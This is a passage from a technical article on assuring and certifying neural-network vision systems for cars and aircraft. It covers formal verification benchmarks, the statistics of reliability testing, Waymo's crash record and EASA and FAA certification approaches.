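| Object detector (reduced YOLOv2) | 8,112 | At least one box still finds the object | 72 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | Same sign after changes of up to 15 per value | 45 |
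| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | Same label after changes of one level | 200 |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 5,376 | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 100 |

The detector, the sign classifiers, the transformers and VGG16 were in an optional track in 2025. In 2026 they moved to the main track, which requires votes from at least half the participants. More teams are evidently willing to attempt them, though they may not succeed.

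Size remains an obstacle. The detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its proposers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. SMIRK's images have more than 130 times as many values. A Collins Aerospace network takes 1.2 million values, slightly more than SMIRK, but it stayed in the optional track and has only six problems, with time limits averaging an hour.

The detector's property also doesn't rule out false detections. It requires the network to keep finding the object with at least one box, so a network that also reported three pedestrians who weren't there could still satisfy it. False detections can cause unnecessary braking, which is one of the two hazards that SMIRK's analysts identified.

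Kaulen also proposed a set of problems for the competition that shows how much the best tool can prove about ordinary image classifiers. The networks had special training to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image for 10,000 test images on each network.

| Images and permitted change per value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct, with a proof | No answer in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
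| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

With changes of 2 levels, the wider network was more accurate but had fewer proofs, in part because the tool ran out of time more than twice as often. With changes of 8 levels, timeouts hardly affected the number of proofs. Proofs were missing mainly because the network got only 57% of the unaltered images right and because, for about a fifth of all images, it gave the correct label but a permitted change could overturn it.

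The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison labeled 75.28% of images correctly under attack with the same limit of 8 levels. That is more than double the 35.49% here, though the networks differ. An assessor who insists on proof must currently accept a much less accurate classifier. If the assessor accepts failed attacks as evidence instead, a better attack could still fool the classifier.

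Developers could also limit the proofs to a small part of the system. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which a classifier simple enough to verify takes over whenever the main one has low confidence. This works only if the main classifier has low confidence when it is wrong. Under attack, Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong labels.

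### Neighbours of a photograph

Suppose a future tool proves a bound of 8 levels for each of 10,000 road photographs. The next frame from the car's camera will almost certainly differ from every photograph by more than 8 levels in at least one pixel, so none of the proofs will cover it. Even a proof for one frame doesn't cover the next, because the car moves nearly two metres between frames at 70 km/h, and a pixel can change by 100 levels or more where the edge of a white line crosses it.

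The indoor classifiers in the competition come closest to dealing with motion. Their properties allow the camera to move, but by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 70 km/h covers in about half a microsecond. The tools receive a lowest and a highest value for each pixel during the movement, and must account for every combination of values within these ranges, including images that no camera movement could produce.

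The car's software could instead try to prove a bound for each frame as it arrives. Even if this were fast enough, a proved bound is a kind of invariant, which establishes little unless the initial label is correct. The calculation for the two-unit network would be just as valid if the inputs came from an empty road. Researchers therefore count a proof in their tests only if the label is correct.

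A proof that a network's label stays the same under small changes to an image can guarantee a mistake. At dusk, a person's coat might be 6 brightness levels above the road behind it. If the proof allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 levels, it also covers a picture of the same road with nobody on it. The network must then give both pictures the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. Engineers would have to choose a smaller limit for such scenes, and there is no general rule for how small it should be.

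Zhao and colleagues conclude that proofs about single inputs are not enough to show that a whole system is safe. Safety depends on the share of wrong labels, weighted by how likely each image is to occur in use. The sets around a few thousand test images contain enormous numbers of pictures but almost certainly don't include the next one the camera takes. Zhao and colleagues would still use such proofs as one reason for initial confidence in a network, then adjust that confidence as failures do or don't occur in operation.

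A tool that solved all 45 traffic-sign properties would establish facts only about images close to nine photographs. The properties use three photographs for each of three networks, with five limits per photograph. One of these networks classified 96.45% of German signs correctly but 88.17% of Belgian ones, on the types of sign that the two collections share. A proof about images close to a German photograph would not have revealed this drop in accuracy.

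### Arithmetic in the proof and in the car

Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round after every operation, so the order of the operations can affect the result. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics card and a chip in a car may add up the same products in different orders and get slightly different scores.

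Rounding would not matter for the two-unit network with changes of 0.1, because the score never falls below 0.1. It could change the label near the limit of 0.15, where the lowest score approaches zero. A sensible proof therefore leaves a margin larger than any rounding error the hardware can produce.

The verification tools also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. The program checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. They acknowledge that these checks raise confidence in the results but don't guarantee them.

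Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount. One tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample slightly outside the permitted set, and the judges could have counted both as correct. In 2026 the input had to obey the limits exactly, and the organisers ran each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the tool got its points, but its answer could not overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

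This problem is larger if a manufacturer shrinks the network for the car, for instance by rounding the weights to eight bits, because the shrunken network is a different function and needs its own proof. The proof also does not cover the resizing and colour conversion that happen before an image reaches the network.

An assessor also has to trust the tool. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no simple way to check the claim that no counterexample exists. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers. In one set, 50 of the 100 problems have a counterexample. In another, the proposers trained networks to hide counterexamples from the usual searches. For vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, the developers had an AI system write the code over two months. But these tools are ordinary software, so people can review their code.

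### Proofs about generated scenes

Proofs would be more useful if they covered changes in a scene, such as a nearer car or different light, instead of changes in pixels. One approach is to train a second network that draws the scene from a few numbers and feed its images into the network under examination. The combined network takes only those numbers as input, so a tool can check whole ranges of them, as with the collision-avoidance networks.

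In one VNN-COMP problem set, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a camera image with a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verification tool has to prove that for a small range of distances and surroundings, the estimate stays within a slightly larger range of distances. This result is meaningful to a safety engineer, unlike one about every pixel changing by 2 levels.

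Another set concerns an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The tool has to show that the steering command stays close to the output of a simple formula, which engineers can then analyse in place of the network.

These proofs cover only the images that the generator can draw. If it never draws a puddle or another aircraft's shadow, the proof does not cover images containing them, and nobody has a requirement that would establish whether the generator's range of images is complete. The images in the distance problem are also only 32 or 64 pixels wide. The distance estimator was part of the generator's training, so the two networks could share an error. For example, the generator might draw vehicles at 20 metres as they look at 25, and the estimator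 might learn to report 20 for those images. The property would then hold, but a car using the estimator would misjudge real distances.

### How much error the controller can tolerate

A controller may not need perfect perception. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and brakes fully when its estimate of the distance falls below 80 metres, in line with SMIRK's four seconds. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop, and it may travel another 2 metres before the next frame. The estimate can therefore be up to 80 − 29 − 2 = 49 metres too high, and the car will still stop in time if the brakes respond at once.

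Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, explain how to turn such a tolerance into a perception contract. The contract M gives, for each true state of the vehicle, the set of estimates that the vision system may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the actual estimate belongs to the permitted set.
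- Correctness: if the controller receives any estimate from the permitted set, the vehicle stays within a chosen set of safe states.

In the example, the contract would be that the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 49 metres. Correctness then involves only the controller and the car's physics, which engineers can analyse with established methods. Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight.

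This means people no longer need to define a pedestrian in pixels or prove that the classifier is always right. But a detector that misses the obstacle altogether produces no estimate, so the 49-metre tolerance does not cover that case. The contract would need a separate clause for missed frames.

Conformance is the difficult condition because it depends on the camera, the network and the weather together. For the lane-keeping system, researchers proved correctness by analysing the program but checked conformance only against recorded data. Experts also have to list the environmental factors that matter. If they list rain and fog but forget low sun, the contract does not cover low sun.

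Miao and colleagues used the idea in reverse to correct errors while driving. Their software starts from the estimate of the car's state and works out which true states could have produced it. If some of those states are dangerous, it acts as if the car were in the riskiest one. They tested this in simulation on a cruise control that used a YOLO detector and a lane-finding network, in several kinds of weather. The correction prevented safety violations in 33 (73%) of the 45 scenarios where the original system had broken its safety rules, and journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average.

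The sets of possible states came from another trained network, because calculating them directly was too complex. Miao and colleagues suspect that the other 12 scenarios failed because these sets did not always include the true state. Engineers can look for such gaps by comparing estimates with measured distances on many drives, in each kind of weather the contract covers.

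## How much testing would show a low failure rate

An assessor who cannot prove that a pedestrian detector always works can still try to measure how often it fails by running it on many images or for many hours and counting the errors. Even if the detector makes no errors, the test supports only a limited claim about its failure rate.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a detector fails on each trial with the same probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

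(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true probability were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty tests of n trials would finish without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

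Targets like SMIRK's take few tests to check this way. If a detector finds 42 pedestrians in a row, a tester can claim a miss rate below 7%. But even after a million images without an error, the true error rate could still be three per million. At that rate, a detector processing 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, would make about 0.3 errors an hour, or one every three hours.

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one aircraft or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Boniol and colleagues limited the probability of an undetected error in each part of their taxiing system to 10⁻⁴ per hour, which ten aircraft could show in about four months of continuous operation. Showing that the whole system meets its limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would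 take one aircraft about 3,400 years.

The amount of testing needed also depends on what engineers count. They can measure missed pedestrians per encounter, and a simulator could stage the 30,000 encounters needed to show a miss rate below one in 10,000. A vehicle can brake for nothing at any moment of a drive, so engineers have to count those errors per hour or per mile.

### Ordinary software had the same problem

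NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) made this point about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met the target would run for ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

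Engineers repair the errors that testing reveals, so the program should improve during testing. Butler and Finelli examined data from a program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd error would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Similarly, retraining a detector on the pedestrians it missed probably removes the common kinds of miss early and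 leaves the rare ones.

They also put the problem in terms of belief. Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing should give it this probability of running for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If testing is the only evidence that a system is reliable, 1,000 hours without a failure give an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing first.

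Most assessors do know something else about a program. Littlewood and Strigini represent this knowledge by two numbers, a and b, and the probability becomes

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

With a = 1 and b = 1,000,000, the assessor believes before the test that there are even odds of a million hours without a failure. A test of 1,000 hours without a failure raises that figure only to 1,001,000 hours, so almost all the assessor's confidence was there before the test.

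For ordinary software, that earlier confidence came from how people designed, wrote and reviewed the program. Much of that evidence is missing for a trained classifier, so testing has to supply a larger share of the evidence than it ever did for ordinary software.

Littlewood and Strigini were not sure that the earlier confidence was justified either. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the expected chance of success on the next is 11/12, well short of near-certainty. In their 2011 retrospective, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, they complained that hardly anyone had collected evidence on how well recommended practices work.

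They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but the test equipment may be inaccurate, and so may the method for deciding which answers are right. For a vision system, the simulator's pictures may be unrealistic, or people may label photographs incorrectly. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test can't show an error rate of three in a million until somebody has checked every disagreement between the detector and the labels.

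Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. It might be possible to quantify reliability in the staged pedestrian encounters, if the simulator is realistic enough.

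### What a million clean images leave open

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but video frames are not independent. A million frames at 30 frames a second is a little over nine hours of driving. If each pedestrian appears in 100 frames, the test contains only 10,000 pedestrians. In Shankar and colleagues' videos, errors clustered in certain scenes, so it is safer to count pedestrians than frames. The bound is then three missed pedestrians per 10,000 instead of three bad frames per million.

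Testers also have to draw the trials from the conditions the car will meet. The failure probability that Zhao and colleagues use weights each wrong label by how likely the image is to occur. Together, the likelihoods of all the images make up the operational profile. If the profile changes, so does the failure probability, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose the million test images contain no snow, 1% of later driving takes place in snow, and the detector errs on 10% of snowy images. Its error rate on the road is then at least 1,000 per million, over 300 times the bound. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another.

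Rare cases can matter even when they barely affect the overall miss rate. A detector might miss every child who runs out from between parked cars. If such a child appears in one encounter in 100,000, a test of 30,000 randomly chosen encounters has a 74% chance of including none. The detector could then complete the test without a miss, and the tester could correctly claim a miss rate below one in 10,000.

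Engineers can stage this case, but only if somebody thinks of it. Staged tests also don't reflect how often each case happens on the road, so testers have to weight the results by that frequency before they can estimate an overall failure rate.

### Two classifiers that find the same images hard

Redundancy, an accepted way to build safe systems, seems to avoid the need for enormous tests. If two classifiers each have an error rate of p and fail independently, they are both wrong on the same image with probability p². Two such classifiers that each err once in a thousand images would both be wrong on about one image in a million, and testers could establish this by testing each on a few thousand images.

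The trouble is that some images are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini use this idea to explain why separately written programs fail together: if one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly trained classifier gets image x wrong. The average of θ over all images is p. Two separately trained classifiers both get image x wrong with probability θ(x)², and the average of that is

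p² + the variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every image is equally hard. In the table, each classifier is wrong on 0.1% of all images, and all its errors fall on the hard ones.

| Share of images that are hard | Error rate on hard images | Both wrong, per million images | Compared with p² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (all alike) | 0.1% | 1 | the same |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 10 times |
| 1% | 10% | 100 | 100 times |
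| 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 times |

The classifiers in this example do not influence each other and need not share any training data. In the last row, the second classifier adds nothing.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of an ordinary program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later experiments confirmed this, though Littlewood and Strigini add that using several versions did improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

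Neural networks differ in the errors they make, but the same images tend to be hard for many of them. For example, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network, and all of them did badly on pixelated photographs. Adversarial examples made for one network can also cause errors in others, which is another sign of shared weaknesses.

Testing can't easily show whether a particular pair of program versions fails independently. Butler and Finelli imagine a system of three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Even if the true rate were once in ten million hours, several hundred times higher, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent.

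Two different kinds of sensor will probably fail together less often than two cameras. For different components, the covariance of their difficulties replaces the variance in the formula. If the scenes that are hard for one sensor are easy for the other, such as fog for a camera or a drinks can for a radar, the covariance is negative, and joint errors are rarer than they would be if the sensors failed independently. Engineers would have to show this for the actual sensors, since a pedestrian behind a parked van may be hard for both.

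### 271 million miles without a driver

The standard for road safety, the record of human drivers, is less demanding than aviation's billion hours. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive for a comparison with human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. Estimating their death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

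Driverless taxis are now approaching the first figure. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Based on the city figures, that is three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The corresponding numbers for crashes that injured a pedestrian are 7 and 93.

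Chance could have changed a count as small as three considerably. A standard 95% interval for it runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure of 58 is exact, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%, so the advantage over average drivers is very unlikely to be luck.

The results for individual cities are less clear. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in three of them. The table shows the rule of three applied to each of these cities.

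| City | Million miles | Serious-injury crashes | Highest rate compatible with the record, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles result is solid and the Austin one is borderline. In Atlanta, average human drivers would be expected to have only about two serious crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

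The comparison also depends on how Waymo calculated the human crash rate. Its researchers took police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. They counted every crash that met their criteria, whoever was at fault. They did not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. A crash enters the serious category only once Waymo has the police report, so the latest count of serious crashes may be too low. But police miss many human crashes, which lowers the human rate, and Waymo corrected for this in the figures for all injuries but not in those for serious ones.

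The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for alert, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for recent models. The study was still under peer review.

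Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, though the company uses legally required crash reports and publishes its data for others to check. Outside analysts note that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the record is little evidence of how safe they would be on a country lane. It also doesn't show whether they have a lower rate of fatal crashes, which Waymo does not compare separately because its taxis have driven too few miles.

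This record is better evidence than any classifier test for someone deciding whether to ride in one of these taxis. But it is poor evidence about the classifier itself, because the taxis also have laser sensors and maps, and can ask a remote human for help. A taxi whose detector missed a pedestrian in a tenth of all camera frames could have the same record if another sensor found the person in time, or if the person stepped back. A manufacturer that used the same network with a single camera could not rely on Waymo's record.

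Somebody also had to judge the taxis safe enough before they drove those miles. Waymo uses the crash data as a check afterwards and decides on each release by other means. The distance is also short by aviation's standard. At an average of 25 mph, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours, and showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take nearly 300 times as long.

### After a software update

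Many versions of Waymo's software drove its 271 million miles. The company argues that separating the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that researchers routinely pool several manufacturers' systems when they study a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging the technology, but an assessor who has to approve a new version needs to know how much of the earlier record applies to it.

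Strictly speaking, none of the old version's record carries over to a retrained version, because retraining can change every parameter. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. The time needed to build a new record depends on the claim. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or roughly 4 million a week. At that rate, if a new version had no serious-injury crash, Waymo could show within about four weeks that it was no worse than human drivers, since 3 divided by 0.21 crashes per million miles is about 14 million miles. Showing that it was no worse than the previous version would take another 271 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or about 16 months. A version exactly as good as the old one would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without such a crash.

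So a company with a large fleet can detect a disastrous update fairly quickly, but only after some crashes. If an update doubles the number of serious crashes, several more versions will have replaced it before the company can tell. A drone maker with twenty aircraft would struggle to detect either kind of update.

### Starting from a justified belief

Since testing alone shows so little, Zhao and colleagues try to restore what design evidence used to provide. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, combines a record of operation with a limited initial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which no assessor can honestly give. The conservative method instead assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit the limited belief.

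A simple case shows how much an initial belief can add. An assessor is 90% sure that a system never fails, and has no opinion on how bad it is otherwise. The system passes n demands. Let u be the chance that a faulty system would have passed them too. The chance of at least one failure in the next n demands is then

0.1(u − u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

The worst case lies between a very bad system, which would almost certainly have failed already, and a very good one, which will probably not fail soon. The expression reaches its maximum of 2.6% when u is about 0.49. The assessor can therefore be at least 97% sure that the system will pass n more demands, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's complete sceptic could be only 50% sure.

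This works well for a short program that may really contain no errors, but few people could claim 90% confidence that a pedestrian detector never fails. Zhao and colleagues accept that some errors are unavoidable, for instance on images that people label differently. An assessor might instead be certain that the detector fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. That guarantees only a 37% chance that the detector will handle another 10,000 demands without failing. Passing more tests does not improve this guarantee, because a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 remains consistent with the assessor's stated belief.

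The assessor also has to justify the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence from each stage of development, including proofs of robustness. These proofs cover images that differ slightly from particular photographs, and nobody has an accepted way to turn them into a percentage. Strigini warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, slides from a 2025 workshop, that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates often turn out to be wrong.

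The published versions of the method mostly assume that demands are independent, the system does not change and the operational profile stays constant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that operators start under restrictions and relax them as the record grows. This limits the harm if the initial belief was wrong, but retraining changes the system, so someone must still decide each time how much of the earlier record to keep.

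### A statistical certificate for an opaque model

Levy and Perl proposed in 2026 that, before any test, a public authority should set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, that the system must withstand. A developer would then sample the system's behaviour to show that it meets the limit. This method needs no initial belief and no access to the network's parameters.

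Their tool takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), rescaling them if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong label would score above a set threshold. A second tool averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

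The tool uses the bell curve to estimate the rate of errors that never occurred in the sample. This is also its weak point, because a few thousand scores can fit the curve well in the middle and still provide no evidence about one-in-a-billion cases. On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates came within 1% of the exact answer. That is impressive for an error rate of several per cent, but it doesn't show that the method works at 10⁻⁹.

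The margin for sampling error causes a different difficulty. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which for a limit δ and 99% confidence requires about

n = ln(100) / (2δ²)

samples. With δ = 10⁻⁹, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, the test would take over 70,000 years. They acknowledge that the inequality is very cautious. Simply counting failures, and finding none, would need about 4.6 billion samples, which a computer could process in two months at a thousand a second. But those samples would still be disturbed copies of existing photographs, not new encounters on new roads.

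Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system but report no measurements. They take their limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour from aviation and compare it with the probability of an error per disturbed image. At 30 frames a second, an hour contains 108,000 images, so a limit per hour is very different from the same limit per image.

A more serious gap is that the tool starts only from images the network already gets right. A detector that missed every wheelchair user could still pass, because the test would never include a picture of one. Levy and Perl's certificate therefore measures how stable correct answers are, so an assessor would need a separate estimate of how often the network is correct.

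The proposal is more useful for organising the decision. It requires an authority to state publicly how many failures it will accept, and it divides that total among causes such as glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. Developers would have to repeat the test after every significant update. Because the tool needs only the network's outputs, an outside laboratory could run it without seeing the manufacturer's parameters.

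## What certifiers accept in place of code review

Aviation authorities have begun to accept trained networks, but only for tasks where a mistake would do little harm. They have not agreed on what should replace code review for the most critical software. The newer car standards don't restrict trained networks to low-harm tasks. To meet them, a manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its stated use.

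### Approval at level D

Level D is the least demanding DO-178C level that has any objectives. It applies to software whose failure would only slightly reduce safety margins, and it has 26 objectives, compared with 62 at level C. Developers must write high-level requirements, test the software against them and keep control of every version, but nobody has to review source code against low-level requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argue that a trained vision network can therefore meet all the existing level D objectives, provided its developers follow certain rules. An assessor can check a requirement such as "recognise 95% of runway signs" by running the network on labelled images, without looking inside it.

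The FAA has already accepted one neural network on these terms. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests altitudes to pilots, uses a small network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (Cofer is at Collins), describes how the approval worked. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The company and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the rules.

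This was an easier case than vision because the pilot sees every suggestion and can ignore it. Engineers can also run the old algorithm to get a reference answer for any input, whereas no algorithm gives the right answer for an arbitrary picture of a runway.

At level C, DO-178C also calls for low-level requirements, and reviewers must trace the code to them. Nobody can write such requirements for a network's parameters. Level C also requires statement coverage, but running a network on a single image achieves it, so the coverage is worthless as evidence.

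The camera system that Boniol and colleagues analysed, which estimates a taxiing aircraft's position, is well beyond this. They classed an undetected error as hazardous, which normally means level B.

### Learning assurance, step by step

In place of code review, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses what it calls "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained network meets its requirements, handles new inputs and is robust. The controls on data, training and testing are meant to provide the confidence that code checks provide for conventional software.

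EASA worked out the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. Learning assurance adds another V for data and training, which makes a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. Its test case is a camera system for detecting other aircraft, and the table gives hypothetical examples of how each step might go for such a system.

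| Step | What engineers do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements management | State what the system and its learned part must do | Detect light aircraft within a set distance in daylight |
| Data management | Collect, label and process separate data for training, validation and testing | Film aircraft against cloud, sea and hills, and mark them in every frame |
| Learning process management | Choose measures of success, candidate designs and the training equipment | Decide how heavily to penalise a missed aircraft |
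| Model training | Train the candidates, compare them on validation data and pick one | Keep one network out of twenty |
| Learning process verification | Run that network on the test data and study where it fails | Find that it often misses aircraft in front of hills |
| Model implementation | Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer | Round its weights to fewer digits |
| Inference model verification and integration | Check speed, memory use and accuracy on that computer | Repeat the accuracy test after rounding |
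| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data met the requirements and that engineers used them properly | Look for test images that are also in the training set |
| Requirements verification | Test the complete system against its requirements | Fly it near other aircraft |

The implementation steps restore much of what code review provides. People can read the code that loads and runs the network, and measure its memory use and running time. EASA also wants developers to document every conversion between the training computer and the aircraft, and to show that none makes the network worse. That would catch mistakes like swapped colour channels or a different resizing function.

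A weaker form of traceability is still possible. An assessor can trace the delivered network back through its training run to the raw data. If the network misses aircraft in front of hills, engineers can check how many training images show hills. Too few is a plausible cause, and they can test it by adding more and retraining. But nobody can work out how the images affect the network just by looking at them, as they could work out the effect of a line of ordinary code by reading it.

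*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of EASA's latest concept paper, says the agency also treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability between requirements and code, which learned systems lack. A developer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred under conditions the system was declared able to handle. This helps rule out misuse, but it doesn't show that the output was right. For example, the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe was inside its operational domain at the time.

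EASA's requirement for explanations is less convincing. Engineers and certifiers are supposed to understand a network well enough to justify what it does, and Bezzecchi and colleagues give heat maps as one way for a vision system to provide that understanding. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heat maps barely change when random numbers replace a network's weights, so an assessor should at least run that check before accepting one. Where full understanding isn't achievable, EASA expects extra safety measures instead. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter and says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that systems whose processing people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Applied literally, that would exclude almost every current vision network from the cockpit.

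### What a generalisation bound can promise

In one of its objectives, LM-04, EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than it did in development. This sounds close to a proof. EASA has also supported a research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting the objective.

Statistics offers a simple bound of this kind. Suppose training picks one network out of N possible ones, using n images drawn independently from the conditions of later use. With confidence 1 − δ, the network's true error rate exceeds its error rate on the training images by at most

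√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters. If each takes 32 bits, there are 2²⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks and ln N is about 166 million. With 100,000 training images, the limit is about 29, or 2,900 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the limit to 10 percentage points would take more than eight billion images. Theorists have found tighter bounds for some networks, but under this simple one, the number of images needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

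Testing on images that were not used in training avoids the problem. The network is fixed before the test, so N is 1 and ln N is zero. For 100,000 test images and 95% confidence, the limit is then about 0.4 percentage points. If the engineers compare 1,000 finished networks on the same test images and keep the best, N is 1,000 and the limit rises to 0.7 points. The formula no longer holds if they use the test results to guide further training. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee unless engineers control it carefully.

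In practice, then, the usable bound comes from testing and has the limits of testing. It applies only if the test images represent real flights. A margin of 0.4 points is four errors in every thousand images. (A test with no errors at all does better, about three in 100,000 by the rule of three.)

### European drafts and the American approach

On 10 November 2025 EASA published draft rules for comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the draft as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. It classifies systems by how much authority they have and how much harm they could do. EASA told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and that safety-related systems may not keep learning in service. Developers can retrain a network on the ground and submit the new version as a documented change.

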